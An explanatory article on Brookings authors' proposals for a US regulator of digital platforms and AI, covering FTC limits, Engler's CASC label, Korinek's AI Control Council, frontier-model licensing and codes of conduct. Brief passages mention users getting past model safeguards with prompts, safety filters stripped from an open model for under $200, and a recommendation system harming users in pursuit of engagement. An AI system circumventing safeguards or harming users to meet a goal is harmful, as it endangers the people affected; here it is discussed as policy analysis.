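# Brookings Proposals for a US Regulator of AI and Digital Platforms

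## Why do these authors want a new federal agency?

The Brookings Institution is a policy research organization in Washington, D.C. Since 2020, Brookings fellows Tom Wheeler and Mark MacCarthy have argued that Congress should create a new federal regulator for large technology companies. The agency would write and enforce rules for firms such as Google, Meta and Amazon, roughly as existing agencies do for broadcasters and banks. Wheeler has since extended the plan to artificial intelligence. Congress has not created the agency, and the two men differ on what it should cover and how it should work.

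Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, from 2013 to 2017. Before that, he headed the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries. He now does consulting work, according to Brookings' page on Tom Wheeler. MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University. He worked on telecommunications for a House committee, then did policy work for ABC's parent company, Visa and a software trade association, according to Brookings' page on Mark MacCarthy.

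Brookings authors speak only for themselves, and the institution takes no position on their proposals. It accepts money from companies that the proposals would regulate. A disclosure under MacCarthy's *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023) lists Meta and Amazon as donors of unrestricted funds, and one under Wheeler's *Governing the AI transition* (2026) lists Google, Meta and Microsoft. Both disclosures state that the donations did not influence the findings. Since both articles propose more regulation of the donors, it would be hard to argue that the donations simply bought the opinions in them.

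### The limits of the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles most federal oversight of technology companies. Congress created it in 1914 to prevent "unfair methods of competition" and later added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to its mandate. It covers almost the whole economy apart from banks and common carriers, the transport and communications companies that must serve any customer. The FTC and the Department of Justice both enforce antitrust law, which protects competition.

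Both bodies work mainly ex post, meaning they wait for a company to break the law and then bring a case against it. An ex ante regulator sets rules beforehand for everyone in the market. In his 2021 Brookings brief, *A focused federal agency is necessary to oversee Big Tech*, Wheeler uses Facebook to explain the difference. The FTC could penalize Facebook for deceiving users about what it did with their information, but that penalty dealt with only one deception by one company. It gave other companies' customers no control over their data, and Wheeler wants a general rule that would.

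The FTC can issue some binding general rules, a process called rulemaking, but Wheeler considers its rulemaking powers too weak for the job. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and a federal appeals court threw it out before it took effect, as Techdirt's *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules* (2026) recounts. This later episode supports his complaint only in part, because a new agency's rules would go before the same courts. The new agency would need broader and clearer powers to do better, and Congress could give those to the FTC too.

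Another reason is the FTC's existing workload, which includes policing funeral directors, robocalls and the labeling of hockey pucks. In the 2021 brief, Wheeler cites a Politico report that the commission had frozen pay and cut staff to afford its antitrust suit against Facebook. He also thinks new duties won't change the habits of an agency with a century of industrial-era precedent.

Antitrust suits take years, and the disputed conduct can continue in the meantime. Winning a suit is also not enough on its own. When the Justice Department broke up AT&T, the old telephone monopoly, the remedy depended on FCC rules about how networks must connect to one another. Wheeler points out that a court that ruled against Google or Facebook would have no comparable agency to turn to.

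### Data, speed and precedent

Many agencies could be criticized as overworked and short of powers. The case for a separate technology regulator rests on the argument that data differs from coal and iron. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) set out the differences in a Harvard paper, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* Phil Verveer had been Wheeler's senior counselor at the FCC, and Gene Kimmelman was a leading consumer advocate.

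Unlike a ton of coal, which only one user can burn and only once, a file of data can be used repeatedly and by many companies at the same time, and each use generates more data. Serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Network effects also make a social network more useful to each member as others join, so the market tends to tip toward a single winner. The winner can then offer its service free to users and charge monopoly prices to the businesses that want to reach them. Wheeler and colleagues also describe a loop, taken from the analyst Azeem Azhar, in which data improves AI, better AI improves products, and better products bring in more data.

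The speed at which new technology spreads makes this harder to police. According to the paper, the telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people, while Android phones took less than six. A regulator that waits for visible harm will therefore act only after the market has settled.

The argument about network effects is standard economics. The claim that digital companies escape diminishing returns is weaker. Wheeler and colleagues support it with a diagram from the *Harvard Business Review*, and they write only that the digital model "appears to know no such limits." Six years later, Wheeler himself described AI models as moving toward commodity status, with shrinking margins, which one would not expect from a self-reinforcing loop.

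In the 2021 brief, Wheeler also argues from history that new economic forces end up needing specialized agencies. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railroads. It put radio under the Commerce Department in 1912, moved broadcasting to a specialized Federal Radio Commission in 1927 and set up the FCC in 1934. That same year it transferred oversight of the securities market from the FTC to the new Securities and Exchange Commission. After the 2008 financial crash, it moved oversight of consumer finance from the FTC to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

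MacCarthy's 2023 article covers much of the same history but notes how slowly Congress created new agencies. The Commerce Department kept its communications role for over twenty years before the FCC existed, and Congress spent half a century adding highways and waterways to the railroad commission's responsibilities. On this evidence, Congress usually tries an existing agency first, so the history is a poor precedent for going straight to a new one.

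### The duty of care and the duty to deal

Wheeler wants Congress to base the agency's authority on two obligations from the common law, the principles that English and American judges developed case by case. In the 2021 brief, he illustrates both with examples from old technology.

The duty of care obliges anyone who provides a good or service to try to identify the harm it may cause and to reduce it. In the mid-1800s, hot cinders from locomotives set fire to barns and haystacks. Under the duty of care, railroads had to fit screens to their smokestacks. Wheeler compares the cinders to digital harms such as the wholesale collection and sale of personal information. Here the duty would require a company to disclose what it collects, give users a say over it, and consider privacy when it designs a product. The company could no longer require users to give up personal data in order to use its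 service.

The duty to deal applies to providers of essential services that face little or no competition. A ferryman could charge for the crossing, but he had to take every traveler on the same terms. Congress applied the principle to the telegraph in 1862, and regulators later extended it to the telephone. The FCC under Wheeler applied it to internet providers through its net neutrality rules, which barred them from favoring some traffic. He observes that the big platforms lobbied hard for those rules. He would hold the platforms to the same standard, so that they could not hoard data or refuse connections that rivals need to compete. The new agency would regulate only dominant companies of "systemic" importance.

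Courts normally enforce a common-law duty when someone sues, after the harm is done. Wheeler wants a new agency to work out in advance what each duty requires of a platform, mainly through behavioral codes that industry and public representatives would help draft. Under this approach, which he calls risk management or agile regulation, the agency would target harmful effects and leave product design to the companies. Because "care" is a vague term, its meaning can change with the technology, but the vagueness also gives whoever runs the agency a great deal of discretion.

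### MacCarthy's argument from data portability

MacCarthy argues for a digital agency on different grounds. He starts from what happens after a legislature passes a sensible-looking law. His main example is data portability, the right to move one's records from one company to another.

The European Union included a right to data portability in its 2018 privacy law. Regulators then had to decide what the right covered, including whether users could take emails and contact lists, which also hold other people's information. As MacCarthy recounts in the 2023 article, they ruled that it covered what a user had provided and the records of the user's interactions, but not what the company had inferred from the user's behavior. Users could transfer other people's details without those people's consent, but the receiving company could not use the details to profile them or send them marketing.

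Europe later required portability again in the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, this time to help rivals win customers. A new social network that receives a user's contact list would want to invite those contacts to join, but the privacy ruling forbids it. Someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much competition. MacCarthy concludes that one regulator should be responsible for both, because two separate agencies would each pursue its own goal and their policies would clash.

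MacCarthy sees the same difficulty with interoperability, which would let users of a rival network exchange messages with Facebook users. Facebook might object that a particular rival is unsafe. The old telephone monopoly's similar objections were often pretexts, but spam and harassment are real risks, and some companies are bad actors. Distinguishing a pretext from a real risk requires knowledge of competition, privacy and content moderation, and he doubts that generalist judges have it.

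This is a good argument for a single regulator but a weaker one for a new regulator, because the FTC already handles both privacy and competition. MacCarthy concedes this, calling the commission the "natural home" for the work among existing agencies. He still objects that the FTC is a law enforcement agency for the entire economy. He wants a sectoral regulator, one that oversees a single field as the FCC does, and he expects the FTC to do one of the two jobs badly if it has to do both.

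So he offers a fallback in which Congress would first pass the new standards for competition, privacy and content moderation and assign them to the FTC. Once the drawbacks had become plain, Congress could move the work to a separate agency, a process that he says might take "years or even decades." In his 2021 brief, Wheeler would also leave the FTC's present powers untouched, but he does not want Congress to repurpose the agency.

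### The case restated for AI

In February 2026 Wheeler marked the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 with *Governing the AI transition*. When the act passed, digital technology was erasing the lines between telephone, cable and broadcasting. Congress told the FCC to find and open the chokepoints through which established companies could shut out competitors, rather than trying to predict the winners. The agency responded with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

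Wheeler sees similar chokepoints in AI, which he describes as a stack with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then models, and on top the applications that people use. A company that controls a lower layer can deny competitors the resources they need to build on it. As models become cheaper and more alike, he expects their owners to seek profit in applications, which would give them more reason to disadvantage independent developers. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) made the same point in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*.

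Wheeler proposes two steps, both under an independent expert agency. Rules set in advance would first secure fair access to computing power, models and distribution. Safety testing, audits, civil rights enforcement and antitrust cases would follow. Wheeler insists on this order because, he argues, nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But this argument confuses access for inspectors with access for competitors. An inspector can examine a model that competitors have no right to build on, and a government could begin safety audits without settling the terms on which startups rent computing power.

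The 1996 Act is also an awkward model. Wheeler himself says that "scale won," with AT&T largely reassembling itself and a few cable companies absorbing the local operators. He concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance. A skeptic could answer that the industry consolidated even though the country had an expert agency, a duty to deal and a hundred proceedings. R Street Institute's *Beyond Preemption*, a discussion among three policy specialists, instead emphasizes that the Act displaced state and local rules with a national framework.

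The following month Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, criticized the White House's new AI policy framework in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They organize their criticism under four words. Accountability means that those who control AI must answer for the results of their decisions. Access concerns who may build on models and computing power, and on what terms. Agency means the power to decide, which they say now sits with a handful of chief executives. Action means enforceable rules and remedies, and under this heading they call for an expert federal agency like those Congress created for railroads and atomic power. The short piece asserts its points rather than arguing for them, and it does not explain why the FTC could not fill this role.

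Wheeler returned to this theme in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (October 2026), objecting that the president's agreement with AI companies lets them define their own oversight.

### Are the existing agencies enough?

Companies often reply that the law already covers most of what AI does. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, proposed in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (June 2026) that lawmakers adapt existing laws for widely used AI applications. Wheeler partly agrees, and in his telecommunications article he quotes Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, as saying there is no AI exception to the laws on the books.

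On a 2024 podcast with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, Wheeler argued that current agencies lack the culture, structure and personnel for the task. That may be true, but money and a new statute could fix much of the problem, and MacCarthy's fallback depends on that. The case for a separate agency depends on whether staff who work only on technology will regulate it better than staff who also oversee other industries, such as funeral homes. The record of the FCC and the securities regulator makes it plausible that they will. Even Walker does not think today's institutions are enough for the most advanced models, for which he suggests a new industry-backed body under federal oversight.

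### What if a president takes the agency over?

Wheeler himself has supplied much of the evidence for a more serious worry. In February 2025, in *Not 'deregulation' but heavy-handed regulation at the Trump FCC*, he described how Brendan Carr, President Trump's choice for chairman, was using the FCC, Wheeler's old agency. Carr had opened investigations of NPR and PBS. He had also reopened a closed complaint about a CBS interview with Kamala Harris and linked it to the FCC's review of a merger that CBS's owner needed. He was investigating Comcast over its diversity programs and had accused Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft of being part of a "censorship cartel."

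Carr did most of this without a vote. An FCC chairman directs the staff and decides what the other commissioners may vote on, so he can open an inquiry alone. A company has trouble appealing when the commission has made no formal decision. The pressure can still work. CBS's owner agreed in July 2025 to pay $16 million to settle a private lawsuit by Trump, and Wheeler predicted that the FCC would now stop "slow-walking" the merger, according to Communications Daily's *Wheeler* (2025).

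By September 2026 Wheeler was calling the FCC a "politics-driven agency" in *The Trump FCC's regulatory guile*. Carr had told Congress that the FCC was not formally independent. The commission had ordered eight ABC stations to apply for license renewal years early, and it had repealed a television ownership limit that constrained Nexstar, a broadcaster the president favored.

Some of this comes from loose wording. The FCC's governing standard is the "public interest," which Wheeler and Alfred Sikes, a Republican former chairman, called "a vague concept whose imprecision invites abuse," according to RBR's *Two Ex-FCC Chairmen Express Carr Commission Concerns*. A duty of care is also broad, and in the 2021 brief Wheeler wanted the agency to apply it as flexibly as circumstances permit. The harms he listed there included misinformation, and a chairman like Carr could easily abuse a legal duty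 to protect the public from it.

The traditional safeguard was job security. Congress gave members of many commissions fixed terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the FTC in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled that precedent 6–3 and held that a president may fire FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution vests executive power in the president alone, and that an agency exercises that power when it issues binding rules, judges cases in-house or sues in federal court. The majority decided only the FTC's case, and the same day the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their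 protection because of the Fed's distinct history. But a digital agency of the kind Wheeler and MacCarthy want would do everything the Court called executive.

MacCarthy (2026) replied within a week in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*. He argues that the ruling changes little, because presidents already picked the chairs of these commissions and the chairs set the agenda. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar point in *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* (2025). MacCarthy still wants a commission of five members, with no more than three from one party. He concedes that its independence is now "attenuated," but does not think a single administrator would offer more protection.

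He is probably right that the chair holds most of the power. If so, a party balance among five members does little against an investigation that the chair opens alone. A president can also leave the other party's seats empty. The FTC, where MacCarthy's fallback would start, had two commissioners out of five after *Slaughter*, both from the president's party, as the National Law Review noted. Within days of the decision, the FTC issued a policy statement asserting that federal law could override some state AI laws, which Branch (2026) describes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*.

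Wheeler appears to have published nothing on what the ruling means for his own proposal. His September 2026 article is about the FCC. His closest comment came a year earlier, when he said on a podcast that Congress would have to step in if the FCC's independence were challenged (Wheeler and Dews, 2025, *What's the FCC's role in regulating broadcast content*). Congress probably can no longer do that by restoring job protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still give a commission less power to begin with, or require a quorum or a supermajority before it acts, though that would slow it down somewhat. Neither requirement would stop a chairman who never calls a vote, unless the law also required a vote to open an investigation.

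In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, proposes that independent auditors outside government do the routine testing of AI companies, because a president cannot fire them. He has in mind a June 2026 case in which the commerce secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models and, according to the company, did not detail the security concern. Wilf-Townsend admits that using auditors has its own problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and her co-authors found that auditors whom factories chose and paid underreported pollution. Their reports became more accurate, and pollution fell, when the auditors were assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and monitored more closely. He would also have a federal agency oversee the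 auditors, and the president could fire its head.

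## Should one agency oversee AI, or many?

A government can put one agency in charge of all AI, or it can leave each existing agency to oversee AI in its own field, so that bank regulators oversee lending software and transport regulators oversee self-driving cars. Between 2021 and 2023, four Brookings authors published designs that combine these approaches to different degrees. Wheeler's is among the most centralized. Alex Engler, then a Brookings fellow, proposed the least centralized design, which would create no new agency for AI.

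### How much of AI should a digital agency cover?

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Wheeler extended his proposal for a digital agency to AI in a Brookings essay, *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. The agency would cover "consumer facing digital services," meaning both the big platforms and the AI services that many of the same companies run. It would identify and measure the risk of a given use of AI, develop a behavioral code with industry experts, and penalize companies that broke it. Oversight would vary with the risk, so a program that improves online games would face far less than one that affects national security.

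Wheeler accepts that the FTC, the securities regulator and others will remain responsible for what AI does in their sectors, but he objects that separate decisions by separate agencies do not amount to a national policy. Nobody would be in charge of AI as a whole under that arrangement, but the essay gives no example of two agencies treating the same AI system inconsistently, or of a harm that fell outside every agency's authority. It also doesn't explain who would decide when the new agency and an old one both claimed a case. In their March 2026 article for Brookings, Wheeler and Baer wrote that AI "is not a single unified subject" and still called for an expert federal agency. These positions are compatible, because one agency could tailor its rules to many uses, but people who want many regulators start from the same premise.

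Supporters of a digital agency have not agreed on the limits of its authority. Many of the people who had proposed one met in Washington in February 2026. Afterwards, *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) listed the questions that still needed work, including which industries the agency should cover and how it should handle overlaps with the FTC and FCC.

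MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, avoids much of this trouble by limiting the regulator to industries named in the statute, with no authority over AI elsewhere in the economy. He suggests five: social media, search, online marketplaces, mobile app infrastructure and advertising technology. Within them, the regulator could act when a company's use of AI threatened competition, invaded privacy or spread disorder in public information. It could pursue sellers on a marketplace whose pricing algorithms amounted to collusion. It could also require a social network to assess the danger of AI-generated content and publish a plan for containing it.

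He stops there for a practical reason: overseeing general-purpose AI, meaning systems usable for many tasks, requires great skill in machine learning but little knowledge of any particular industry, while a sectoral regulator needs the reverse. If Congress wanted an agency for general-purpose AI, he would make it a separate body, but in May 2023 he left open whether Congress should create one.

He says the digital regulator should not oversee providers of general-purpose AI, but he also wants it to be able to demand a legal basis for training data taken from online services. He cites Italy's privacy authority, which barred ChatGPT in 2023 until its maker, OpenAI, addressed the authority's concerns. OpenAI was a provider of general-purpose AI, so a privacy rule about training data would involve the digital regulator in overseeing such companies anyway.

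### Giving existing agencies new powers

In an August 2023 paper for Brookings, Engler focused on decisions about who gets a job, a mortgage or a college place, how much care an insurer pays for, and what a house is worth. Software now makes or shapes most of these decisions, he wrote, while the civil rights and consumer laws that govern them date from when people made them. He thinks the best remedy would be to update every one of those laws, but he doubts that Congress could do it. In an interview with FedScoop, *A new idea for AI regulation*, he added that reopening the laws might weaken them.

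His alternative has two parts, both of which apply to about fifteen existing agencies and departments, including the Department of Education, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination.

The first is an administrative subpoena, an agency's order to hand over documents or give testimony. An agency could use it to obtain data, code, models and technical records, and to interview the people who built or used a system. The agency could use the subpoena only where the system significantly affected something it already regulates, and it would have to protect private data and trade secrets.

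The second is a legal label, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC). An agency would apply it to a whole category of software that does the same job, such as programs that analyze résumés, whoever makes them. To do so, the agency would have to demonstrate three things:

- The category can put at risk people's access to health care, to essential services, or to opportunities such as work, housing and credit.
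- It affects many people. Either it reaches more than a fixed number of US residents, for which Engler suggests perhaps 500,000, or it reaches more than 25 percent of a specific affected population, such as a protected class or an occupation.
- It influences decisions that the agency already has authority from Congress to regulate.

Once a category qualified, the agency could write binding rules for it. The rules could require companies to tell people that software is judging them, explain its results, let people correct wrong data, and offer an alternative to the algorithm to anyone with a good reason to ask for one. They could also set standards for accuracy, non-discrimination and privacy, and require companies to keep their code and records. The agency would impose only the requirements that addressed the risk it had found. It could sue for an injunction, civil penalties or repayment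 to the people harmed. No other agency could regulate the same category.

An agency would first identify a category of software that might qualify. It would then use subpoenas to study how companies across the market build and use that software. If the evidence met the criteria, the agency would apply the label and write rules through ordinary rulemaking, with public comment. Afterward, it would keep using subpoenas to check compliance and decide when to revise the rules.

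Engler's main argument against a central algorithm regulator is that the human and automated parts of a decision are hard to separate. In hiring, for example, a program may rank the applicants and a recruiter may pick from the top of the list, and discrimination can enter at either step. A central regulator would oversee the program while another agency oversaw the recruiter. It would also know less about hiring or lending than the specialized agencies do, and it would take over more of their work as automation spread. Engler limits his argument to decisions like these. He thinks a new agency is worth considering for data privacy and online platforms, which Wheeler's and MacCarthy's proposals were originally meant to address.

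This argument is strong on hiring and credit but weaker on expertise. Existing agencies know their fields but often can't audit a model, and Engler concedes that his plan does nothing by itself to supply staff who can. Some fifteen agencies would be looking for the same scarce specialists.

Engler also acknowledges that rulemaking is slow. A 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the sixteen rules it examined took four years on average. At that pace, a rule begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would have been ready in late 2026. He acknowledges that the method is retroactive too, because an agency can't act on a category until it reaches a great many people. He sees this threshold as a benefit for startups that invent a new kind of product, but it would also leave a new kind of harm unregulated until it had spread. He suggests that Congress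 could name some categories in advance. It could also give everyone a few basic rights, such as notice and non-discrimination, and let individuals sue to enforce them.

### A council for harms that no agency covers

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and a Brookings fellow, proposed a new agency that he calls an AI Control Council. His Brookings essay, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, draws on the leaked company documents known as the Facebook Files.

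Korinek separates two problems. Direct control is the technical problem of getting an AI system to do what its operator wants. Amazon had this problem when its résumé-screening system turned out to be biased against women. Social control is the problem of making sure that what the operator wants is acceptable to society. Facebook's recommendation system was very good at keeping users engaged, but according to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company put engagement ahead of preventing harms it knew about, including harm to teenage girls' body image. The system was pursuing the goal the company had set, so better engineering would not have solved this problem.

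For direct control, the council would pay for research that companies have too little incentive to do. For social control, it would decide which advanced systems to oversee, based on criteria such as model size, computing power and the number of people reached. It could require companies to assess a system's effects, and it could also run its own audits and experiments, order remedies and publish the lessons.

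Other agencies would keep the work they already do. If a self-driving car crashed, the highway safety agency would handle the case and the council would advise. The council would step in when an AI system had effects that no agency covered or that spanned several agencies' fields. Korinek's hypothetical example of the second kind is a social network that shows gloomy posts to stockbrokers to move the market and profit from it, in a way that market manipulation rules do not cover. The council would investigate alongside the Securities and Exchange Commission.

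These cases illustrate the problem with sector-by-sector regulation that Wheeler's essay describes without examples. They also suggest a smaller remedy than his, an agency that would cover the gaps between other agencies and lend them its experts. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a gap, and a company under investigation by the council would have a strong incentive to argue that its case belonged to another agency.

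### A biased hiring program under each design

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells employers a program that ranks applicants for electrician jobs. The program recommends 30 percent of the men and 18 percent of equally qualified women. Nobody intended the difference, so a lawyer would call it disparate impact, meaning a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group.

The EEOC is the obvious agency to deal with this, but in 2023 Engler pointed out that it could not directly enforce the law against a vendor for developing and selling a discriminatory program. Its rulemaking power is also narrower than that of many agencies. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, allows it to issue only "procedural regulations" (U.S. Code § 2000e–12). CASC would let the EEOC set binding standards for the software and apply them to the vendor.

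First the category would have to qualify. Hiring software plainly affects access to work, and the EEOC already regulates hiring, so whether the category qualifies depends on how many people it reaches. If 80,000 people apply for electrician jobs in a year and the vendor's program scores 12,000 of them, that is 15 percent, which is too few. But the test counts every program that does the same job. If competing products score another 10,400 people, the total is 22,400, or 28 percent, and the category passes. It would still fall far short of the other test's threshold of 500,000 people, but the percentage test is meant to cover software that dominates a small field.

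The result depends heavily on which population the agency chooses. If 4,000 of the people scored were women, and the EEOC measured them against 5 million women looking for work, coverage would be 0.08 percent. A vendor would surely challenge that choice in court, and Engler's paper does not settle it. The agency could avoid the challenge by defining the category as all résumé-ranking software, which would very probably cover enough people to pass. The percentage measures only how many people the software scores, so the agency would have to show the risk to women separately.

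MacCarthy's digital regulator would not handle the case, because hiring software is not one of the five industries it would cover. He notes that governments can still influence a vendor by regulating its customers. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias, so a vendor that wants to sell there needs the audit. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published five months after his first article, MacCarthy (2023) assigned hiring discrimination to the EEOC and urged Congress to put Engler's idea at "the top of its agenda."

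Korinek's council would also let the EEOC lead, and would lend it people who could analyze how the program works. The council might help establish whether the vendor had failed to control its own product, as Amazon had, or had faithfully reproduced what employers wanted.

This case is hardest to classify under Wheeler's design. Employers buy the program, so it may not count as a consumer-facing service. If the digital agency did cover it, that agency would enforce a behavioral code against the vendor while the EEOC remained responsible for discrimination in hiring, which is the double regulation Engler warns about.

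Three of the four designs therefore rely on the EEOC, which has been retreating from such cases since January 2025, when it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In September 2025 it told its field offices to close every investigation of a disparate-impact charge by the end of the month, and it has cut many of the statisticians and labor economists who analyze such charges, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the agency was close to rescinding decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination. New CASC powers would have changed little, because the EEOC would not have wanted to use them.

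A single AI agency would probably have done no better. In April 2025, the president directed agencies across the government by executive order to give disparate-impact discrimination cases low priority, and he could have given a digital agency the same order. The FTC abandoned such cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Private lawsuits have continued, and one of them may close the vendor gap. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through screening software made by Workday and got none. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge let his disparate-impact claims go ahead, on the theory that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their "agent." Title VII covers employers' agents. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*,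 argues that the theory rests on the statute and common law, so it does not need the guidance that the EEOC withdrew. The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated, and the theory would not cover a vendor whose product only stores or sorts applications.

The suit dates from February 2023, so this is a slow remedy. But it has continued after a change of president that stopped the EEOC's own investigations. The right to sue, which Engler mentions as a possible addition to his plan, now looks like one of its most important parts.

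### Who would oversee a frontier model?

A frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest current capability, can screen résumés, write software and answer medical questions. CASC classifies software by the job it does, so a model that does many jobs is not a category of its own. Engler told FedScoop that he does not tackle "just the existence of large AI models." An agency could act once a lender used the model to decide on mortgages, but it could not regulate the model before anyone used it for such a purpose.

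MacCarthy's digital regulator would not regulate AI models either, except where one of the five industries used them. In October 2023 he opposed regulating AI models at all, preferring laws against the harms they make worse. He has since changed his position. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy 2026) proposes that every frontier model be licensed by a government body, which it does not name.

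Wheeler's agency would cover frontier models because it would regulate the companies that offer them, but he says little in his 2023 essay about how it would judge a model with thousands of uses. Korinek's council could cover them directly by selecting systems based on size and computing power. In his 2021 essay, he names GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, as a system whose maker might have to assess its potential to manipulate consumers.

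In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a January 2024 article for the legal site Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue for regulating the models themselves. They agree that rules on use can deal with many harms but give three reasons why such rules are not enough. First, developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers had worked with GPT-3 for nine months before they found that telling it to think step by step made it more capable. Second, safeguards are unreliable, and users regularly get around them with prompts. Third, a capability spreads quickly after release. Researchers had stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's openly released models for less than $200. By the time a sectoral regulator saw a dangerous use, it might be too late to withdraw the model.

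Anderljung and Korinek want a new federal body, possibly inside the Commerce Department, to lead this work. For the riskiest systems, the developer would have to make a "safety case," an argument backed by evidence that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, and the regulator would scrutinize it. They suggest initially choosing which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations taken from an order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. They admit that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. They expect the rules to apply to a handful of rich companies and warn that this might concentrate the market further.

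This body would be narrower than the 2021 council, which would also have covered social networks. It would be compatible with Engler's plan, since one agency could examine the most capable models while the existing agencies police how people use them.

The White House at first wanted only existing agencies to oversee AI. Its March 2026 framework urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," PYMNTS reported, but did not include the new powers that Engler thinks those agencies need. By July the White House was reviewing a plan for a frontier-model body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and the securities regulator supervises. Nguyen, Elham Tabassi (who directs Brookings' AI initiative) and Duffy examined the idea that month in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They would let AI companies pay for shared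 testing tools but not for setting the standards, and would have public-interest institutions do the testing.

A separate frontier body would still have to share some cases with other agencies. If the electricians' program ran on a frontier model, the EEOC could use the subpoena power Engler proposes to examine how the model affected the ranking, while the frontier body tested whether the same model could help with cyberattacks. The agencies would usually not conflict, because they would be looking for different things, but they could disagree over a remedy. Retraining the model to rank women fairly might change how it behaved elsewhere, and the frontier body might then want to test it again.

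## Should the regulator use codes of conduct or licenses?

A regulator can write general rules that every company must follow, or it can require companies to get a license from the government before offering a product. Wheeler prefers rules, in the form of behavioral codes that companies help draft. MacCarthy now wants licenses for frontier models. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has also been deciding, without any licensing law, when companies may release some of those models to the public.

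### How a code would take shape

In a Brookings essay, *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Wheeler proposes writing rules of conduct much as phone companies write technical standards, but with a government agency in charge. Phone companies jointly write the standards that let their equipment work together, and they have revised them from 1G to 5G as the technology improved.

One of his examples of AI misuse is voice-cloning fraud. A scammer takes as little as three seconds of someone's speech from an online post, and software turns it into a convincing phone call from a relative. The fraud is already illegal, and Wheeler counts it among the "old-fashioned abuses" that existing agencies can prosecute. A code could go further and bind the companies that sell the software. As a hypothetical illustration, such a code would pass through six steps:

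1. The agency names the problem and sets a timetable. Here it allows nine months to deal with products that copy a voice without the speaker's consent.
2. The agency publishes its own report on the harm and the possible remedies, which Wheeler calls the "prosecutor's brief." It might add up the losses and show that several popular products accept any recording a user uploads.
3. Experts from industry, civil society and government draft a code. Software companies, banks and advocates for older people might agree that a speaker must read out a consent statement before a product copies the voice.
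4. The group submits its draft, and the agency approves or edits it line by line. If the companies had won an exemption for free trial accounts, the agency could strike it out.
5. The approved code becomes binding, and the agency can act against a company that ignores it.
6. An advisory group tracks the results. If scammers switched to software that they run on their own computers, the group would report it and the process would start again.

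Wheeler's 2021 Brookings brief calls for public comment and a vote by the agency's commissioners before a code takes effect. If the group fails to produce a standard in time, the agency writes one itself through ordinary rulemaking. Otherwise, a company that wanted no rule could prevent one by stalling.

But the backstop, ordinary rulemaking, can take years, as Engler acknowledges. A company could drag out nine months of talks and then go much longer without a rule. Even a successful code would have to go through public comment under the 2021 version. Wheeler doesn't estimate how much time his process would save.

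### Brokers and power companies as models

Wheeler offers two precedents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which Wheeler misnames the "Energy" Reliability Corporation, writes standards to prevent blackouts and answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, though Wheeler writes that Congress created it. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress provided for a body that could set binding standards, and FERC gave NERC that role in 2006.

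These cases show that an industry body can draft binding rules under federal supervision. Both organizations are more independent than Wheeler's drafting groups would be. They are permanent, have their own staff, and enforce the rules they write, whereas Wheeler would leave enforcement to the agency.

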